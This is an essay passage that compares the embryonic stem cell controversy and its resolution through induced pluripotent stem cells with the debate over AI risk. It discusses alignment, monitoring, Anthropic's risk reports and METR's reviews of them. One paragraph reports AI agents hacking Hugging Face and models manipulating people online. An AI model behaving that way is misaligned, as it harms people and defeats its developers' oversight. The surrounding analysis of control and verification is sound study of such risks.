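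Other supporters appealed to the duty to the sick. The Stanford biologist Irving Weissman told a Senate hearing in 2004 that people who ban or delay research that could save lives are "directly and morally responsible" for the lives lost. One objection, from the essay in The New Atlantis, is that this treats ordinary life as a permanent emergency, which would excuse almost any means. Weissman's principle is too strong as he stated it, because it would also rule out patient consent rules, which slow research but which hardly anyone wants to abolish. He was right, though, that people can die because of delay. How much weight those deaths deserve depends on the chance that the research will work, which nobody knew in 2004. But if the embryo has a person's standing, even a certain cure would not justify killing it, so the argument works only for people who already reject that premise.

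The premise about complicity also counted against Bush's own compromise. The American Prospect (2001) argued that anyone who thinks destroying an embryo is murder can't escape complicity by picking a deadline of nine in the evening on 9 August. Bush's defenders could reply that a surgeon who transplants a murdered man's organs has no share in the murder, as long as the transplant doesn't encourage anyone to commit another. Bush had designed the cutoff to meet that condition. The Vatican reasoned similarly in December 2020 when it told Catholics they could accept COVID-19 vaccines developed with cells from long-ago abortions if they had no alternative. On that reasoning, whether it is acceptable merely to use the cells depends partly on whether there is an acceptable alternative.

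The public never settled on either side. In a 2008 poll described in The New Atlantis, 52 percent supported embryonic stem cell research after hearing that it destroys embryos. But 62 percent agreed that an embryo is a developing human life that nobody should destroy for research, so some people must have held both opinions. The Center for American Progress, a liberal research institute, said most Americans shared the moral case for the research, but opponents could have cited the 62 percent result for their side.

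### Making the cells without an embryo

By 2005 Bush's President's Council on Bioethics was looking for a way around the disagreement. Its white paper, *Alternative Sources of Pluripotent Stem Cells*, said that all parties had "something vital to defend" and considered four proposals: taking cells from embryos that had already died, removing one cell from a living embryo without killing it, engineering something that yields stem cells but could never become an embryo, and turning adult cells back into an embryo-like state.

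The first three proposals would have raised new questions, such as when an embryo is dead or whether the engineered entity was a disabled embryo. Reprogramming adult cells raised no such questions, but nobody knew how to do it.

Nearly all the cells in a body carry the same genes, and a liver cell differs from a nerve cell mainly in which genes are active, as The New Atlantis' *The Science of Embryonic Stem Cell Research* (2012) explains. The cloning of Dolly the sheep had shown that an egg can reset an adult cell's pattern of gene activity. Shinya Yamanaka of Kyoto University wanted to find out whether a few genes could do this without the egg.

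Yamanaka and his colleague Kazutoshi Takahashi listed 24 genes that seemed important in mouse embryonic stem cells and used viruses to carry extra copies into mouse skin cells. They had altered the skin cells so that a drug would kill any that did not start to behave like embryonic ones. No single gene produced surviving colonies, but all 24 together produced a few. They then left out one gene at a time to see which omissions stopped the colonies from forming, and narrowed the list to four. The surviving cells were the first iPSCs, and the two scientists published the result in August 2006.

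In November 2007 Yamanaka's team reported that the same four genes worked in human cells. On the same day Thomson's team in Wisconsin reported success with a partly different set of four. With these early methods, fewer than one cell in a thousand changed, the viruses left the added genes permanently in the cells' DNA, and one of Yamanaka's four genes can cause cancer. Scientists later found ways to avoid most of these problems.

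iPSCs made the third premise of the moral argument irrelevant. People who disagreed completely about embryos could all accept cells that came from an adult's skin. The cells could also match the patient they came from, and getting that match had been the main reason to clone human embryos and collect eggs for cloning. Ian Wilmut, who had led the team that cloned Dolly, said he would give up his plans to clone human embryos. A New York Times headline suggested that Thomson, who had helped start the stem cell war, might end it.

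### Who deserves the credit?

Bush's supporters said his 2001 funding policy had made the discovery of induced pluripotent stem cells (iPSCs) possible. An essay in The New Atlantis argues that iPSCs owe their existence, or at least much of their early momentum, to that policy. *James Thomson and the Bush ESCR Funding Policy*, published in First Things, argues that the restriction kept the embryo's moral status in dispute, and that the breakthrough might not have happened without that dispute.

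The history gives little support to the claim that the American funding rule produced the technical alternative. Yamanaka worked in Japan on Japanese grants, and he had chosen his goal by about 2000, before Bush took office. Bush ordered NIH to look for alternatives in June 2007, ten months after Yamanaka's mouse paper. Yamanaka also had a moral motive. Louttit (2026), in *Lozier Institute on NIH's Request for Information*, quotes him as seeing "such a small difference between it and my daughters" when he looked at an embryo through a microscope. So the moral objection may deserve some credit for the alternative, even if the American funding rule does not.

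The method also came out of embryonic stem cell research. Yamanaka chose his candidate genes from what biologists had learned about mouse embryonic cells, and both teams compared their human iPSCs with hESCs to see whether the reprogramming had worked. Thomson's team looked for genes that were especially active in hESCs and first tested combinations of them on cells grown from an hESC line. Bush's policy allowed federal funding for research on that line, so the policy did help, by funding work on embryonic cells.

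Thomson denied that the policy had been vindicated. In a December 2007 article in The Washington Post with Alan Leshner, who headed the country's largest general scientific society, he argued that both teams had depended on earlier hESC research and had succeeded despite the restrictions. In an interview that First Things quotes, he said the controversy had lasted so long mostly because Bush was elected. Had the work become normal science eight years earlier, he said, "we'd be past it already". The First Things writer, who did not want the work to become normal, treats this as praise. Thomson also had an interest in the argument, because the policy had restricted his field.

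A more modest claim is that federal policy encouraged laboratories to adopt iPSCs once they existed. FASEB, the federation of biological societies, says federal limits prompted the shift "in part". But it dates the shift to the last decade, long after Bush's cutoff had ended. Around 2018, according to figures in The New Atlantis, NIH was spending about $266 million a year on hESC research and about 50 percent more on human iPSCs. By then many laboratories probably preferred iPSCs because they could be made from anyone's skin or blood and the work needed fewer approvals.

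### What was left of the dispute

The argument became much quieter after 2007, but hESCs stayed in use. Reprogrammed cells (iPSCs) can keep traces of the skin cells they came from and can pick up mutations during reprogramming. Scientists check whether an iPSC is truly pluripotent by comparing it with an hESC, which the ISSCR calls the "gold standard". The ISSCR also lists late-stage trials of hESC-based treatments for Parkinson's disease, type 1 diabetes and a form of epilepsy, and says that nearly half of the world's trials of hESC products are in the United States.

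When NIH asked in 2026 how far other methods could replace hESCs, the old dispute resumed. Louttit, responding for the Charlotte Lozier Institute, an anti-abortion research group, urged NIH to stop funding hESC research. Louttit wrote that the only stem cell therapies with full American approval use adult cells, and that since 2019 iPSC trials have multiplied while hESC trials have tapered off. Louttit also warned that Americans might refuse treatments made from embryos, as some refused COVID-19 vaccines because of their link to abortion, but didn't say how many had.

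The ISSCR replied that other cells cannot replace hESCs. FASEB agreed that the two are not fully interchangeable, but said existing lines are enough for testing whether new iPSCs are pluripotent. That weakens the argument that more lines are needed because hESCs are the "gold standard". It still wanted NIH to end its pause on new lines, because biologists disagree about what counts as pluripotent, and it asked NIH to set scientific criteria for when research needs a new line. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Share your feedback with the NIH* also argues for new lines, saying they would add genetic diversity and be relevant to more diseases.

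The ISSCR also said that new restrictions "would not prevent a single human embryo from being destroyed", according to the Progress Educational Trust, a British charity that supports the research. That claim is probably too strong, because researchers have less reason to derive a cell line that no federal grantee can use. It also doesn't answer the complicity premise, since someone who objects to benefiting from a wrong will still object when the wrong is long past.

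Louttit argues in a comment that even a good scientific reason for using hESCs would not be sufficient, because society already limits useful research on ethical grounds. The National Catholic Bioethics Center (2026) and three other Catholic groups also wrote to NIH in defense of human dignity. These opponents welcome iPSCs as a way to avoid a wrong, but they would still have considered hESC research wrong if iPSCs had failed. Most of the public had never held all the premises of this objection, and an alternative nearly as good as hESCs was enough for them to drop the issue.

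### A present wrong and a forecast harm

Opponents of embryonic stem cell research objected to destroying embryos, which happened each time a scientist derived a new line, so the harm they saw was certain while the benefits were still predictions. In the dispute over catastrophic AI risk, the harm is predicted, and many of the benefits, such as help with programming and mathematics, already exist.

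With AI, the people who want restrictions are the ones who have to argue from uncertainty. A senator who voted against hESC funding gave up cures that might never come, while one who votes to halt the training of more capable models gives up improvements that customers can reasonably expect within months, to prevent a disaster that may never happen. Delay is therefore harder to defend to the public in AI, even if the possible harm is far larger. But evidence can change people's minds about AI, which it could not do about embryos. Someone who expects AI to escape control should become less worried if very capable models behave well for years, and someone who doesn't expect it should become more worried if those models behave badly.

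The harm is also becoming less speculative. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, cites an attack in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, and cases in which Anthropic's models manipulated people on the internet. Benton expects "much worse to come". These incidents make the warnings more credible because the models did things their developers did not want. They are still far less severe than human extinction, and the claim that AI will cause harm on that scale remains a forecast.

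### A technical alternative for AI

The nearest thing to iPSCs in AI would be a way to get the benefits without the danger. Alignment research and better ways to monitor systems that may not be aligned are both candidates. A different approach is to build less general systems. AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins but does not pursue goals, and its makers won a share of a Nobel Prize for it. In 2025, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict but not pursue goals in the world.

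Laboratories adopted iPSCs because the cells did nearly the same job with less trouble. Some alignment methods have spread for a similar reason. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers makes it safer in some respects and also much easier to sell. Narrow systems do only part of a general model's job, so a company that switched to them would lose customers to one that didn't. Narrow systems could replace general models in fields where a single task matters most, but a scientist with AlphaFold still needs a person or another system to plan the experiments.

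An AI fix is also much harder to verify. Any biologist could read Yamanaka's method and see that it used no human embryo, and other laboratories soon repeated it. They could compare the resulting cells with hESCs, whose behavior they knew. AI researchers have no such standard for superhuman systems, because nobody has one that is known to be safe. They can learn something by deliberately training a misaligned model and checking whether their tests catch it, but a model that became misaligned by accident might behave differently.

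### How much safety can a developer show?

Anthropic has published arguments that its models are safe enough. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk that misaligned models would contribute to a catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) raised the rating to low. That rating rests on a chain of claims stated as likelihoods. For example, Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that a model has severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects its behavior everywhere. If a model does, the company thinks its safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

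METR, an independent organization that tests AI models, reviewed this argument in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut parts of it, but did neither. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic damage. They gave much less credit to alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

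That conclusion is reassuring about the models of July 2026, but the reason for it will stop holding as models improve. METR's earlier *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) based some of its confidence on weeks of public use without a major incident, which is also weak evidence about a stronger successor.

In November METR assessed a different danger, that AI would speed up AI research beyond anyone's control, and it had far more access than before. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) again agrees that the catastrophic risk was low, but finds it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers cannot check most of the reasoning because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had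 found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. That is a real concern, since publishing the evidence might speed up the race that worries METR. But the redactions leave outsiders trusting METR's judgment, and METR reports that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the field is not ready for verification at all. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a system would try to undermine human control, and that companies' safety claims are too imprecise to prove or disprove. Cotra wants outside investigators to produce evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that other scientists can judge the investigators too. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz traces the underlying disagreement to how hard the technical problems are. In *Anthropic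 Versus Anthropic* (2026), Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic looks good to someone who thinks the problems are hard but within reach of its methods. If they are much harder, "things look rather grim for everyone".

### One objection and many

Even a proven alignment method would satisfy only some of AI's critics. People who opposed human embryonic stem cell research objected mainly to the source of the cells, and scientists could make similar cells from a different source. Critics of AI mostly object to what the systems do or who controls them.

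| Objection to AI | Would reliable alignment answer it? | Would narrower systems answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Humans lose control | Yes, if outsiders could verify it | Mostly |
| People lose their jobs | No, a dependable model can replace more of them | Partly |
| A few companies or governments gain too much power | No, the model would obey its owner | Partly |
| Criminals misuse it | Partly, if the model refuses and nobody can undo its training | Partly, though a biology model could still help make a weapon |
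| Developers trained it on writers' work without permission | No | No |

Some fixes would make other problems worse. A government that wanted to watch all its citizens would find a perfectly obedient model more useful than an unreliable one, and employers would replace staff with it sooner.

Writers' complaint that developers trained on their work without permission is the closest to the embryo objection, because it concerns how developers made the model. It also has the same kind of solution. Developers could train only on text whose owners had agreed, which would satisfy writers who object only to the copying. But many writers also fear losing work to the models, and for them a licensed model would be just as bad.

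The stem cell dispute also involved more than one objection. Induced pluripotent stem cells (iPSCs) did not address the price of treatments or the clinics that sold fake ones, and they gave scientists a new way to build models of embryos, which has raised further questions about moral status. But presidents and legislatures had acted because embryos were being destroyed, and this most important part of the opposition lost its urgency once laboratories had another source of stem cells.

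### Who was on each side

Stem cells became a partisan issue in the United States because the moral status of embryos was already part of the abortion debate. Speakers at the 2004 Democratic convention said "stem cell" twenty times, by The New Atlantis' count, and the 2008 Republican platform called for a ban on all embryonic stem cell research, public or private. Votes in Congress were less divided along party lines. In May 2005, 50 House Republicans voted to loosen Bush's policy and 14 Democrats voted against loosening it. Senator Orrin Hatch, a Republican who opposed abortion, supported the research because he thought life begins in the womb, not in a laboratory freezer. Some opponents of California's Proposition 71 supported abortion rights but worried about the women who would supply eggs for cloning.

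No such older dispute divides people by party on AI. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, half of Republicans and half of Democrats were more worried than excited about AI in daily life. That October, Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, both signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until the public wants it and scientists broadly agree that it can be safe. Pope Leo XIV has made AI one of his main concerns, so the Catholic Church, which led the opposition to hESC research, is again among the critics.

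Support for light AI regulation also crosses party lines. A campaign fund backed by technology investors and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, supports candidates of both parties who favor it. The parties could still divide over the issue, because the Trump administration has resisted strong regulation, Democrats have sponsored most of the strictest federal bills, and voters often adopt their party's position once its leaders have one.

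The stem cell opponents were a narrower group than the critics of AI, but they had a specific demand, that the government not pay for the destruction of embryos. Bush could give them most of it in one speech. The critics of AI include union members worried about wages, parents worried about chatbots and researchers worried about extinction. They can agree to stop a bill that would override state laws, as 99 senators did in 2025, but they would have trouble agreeing on a law to replace it. If researchers solved alignment, many of the people worried about extinction would have much less reason to stay in the coalition, but the union members and parents would still want most of what they want today.
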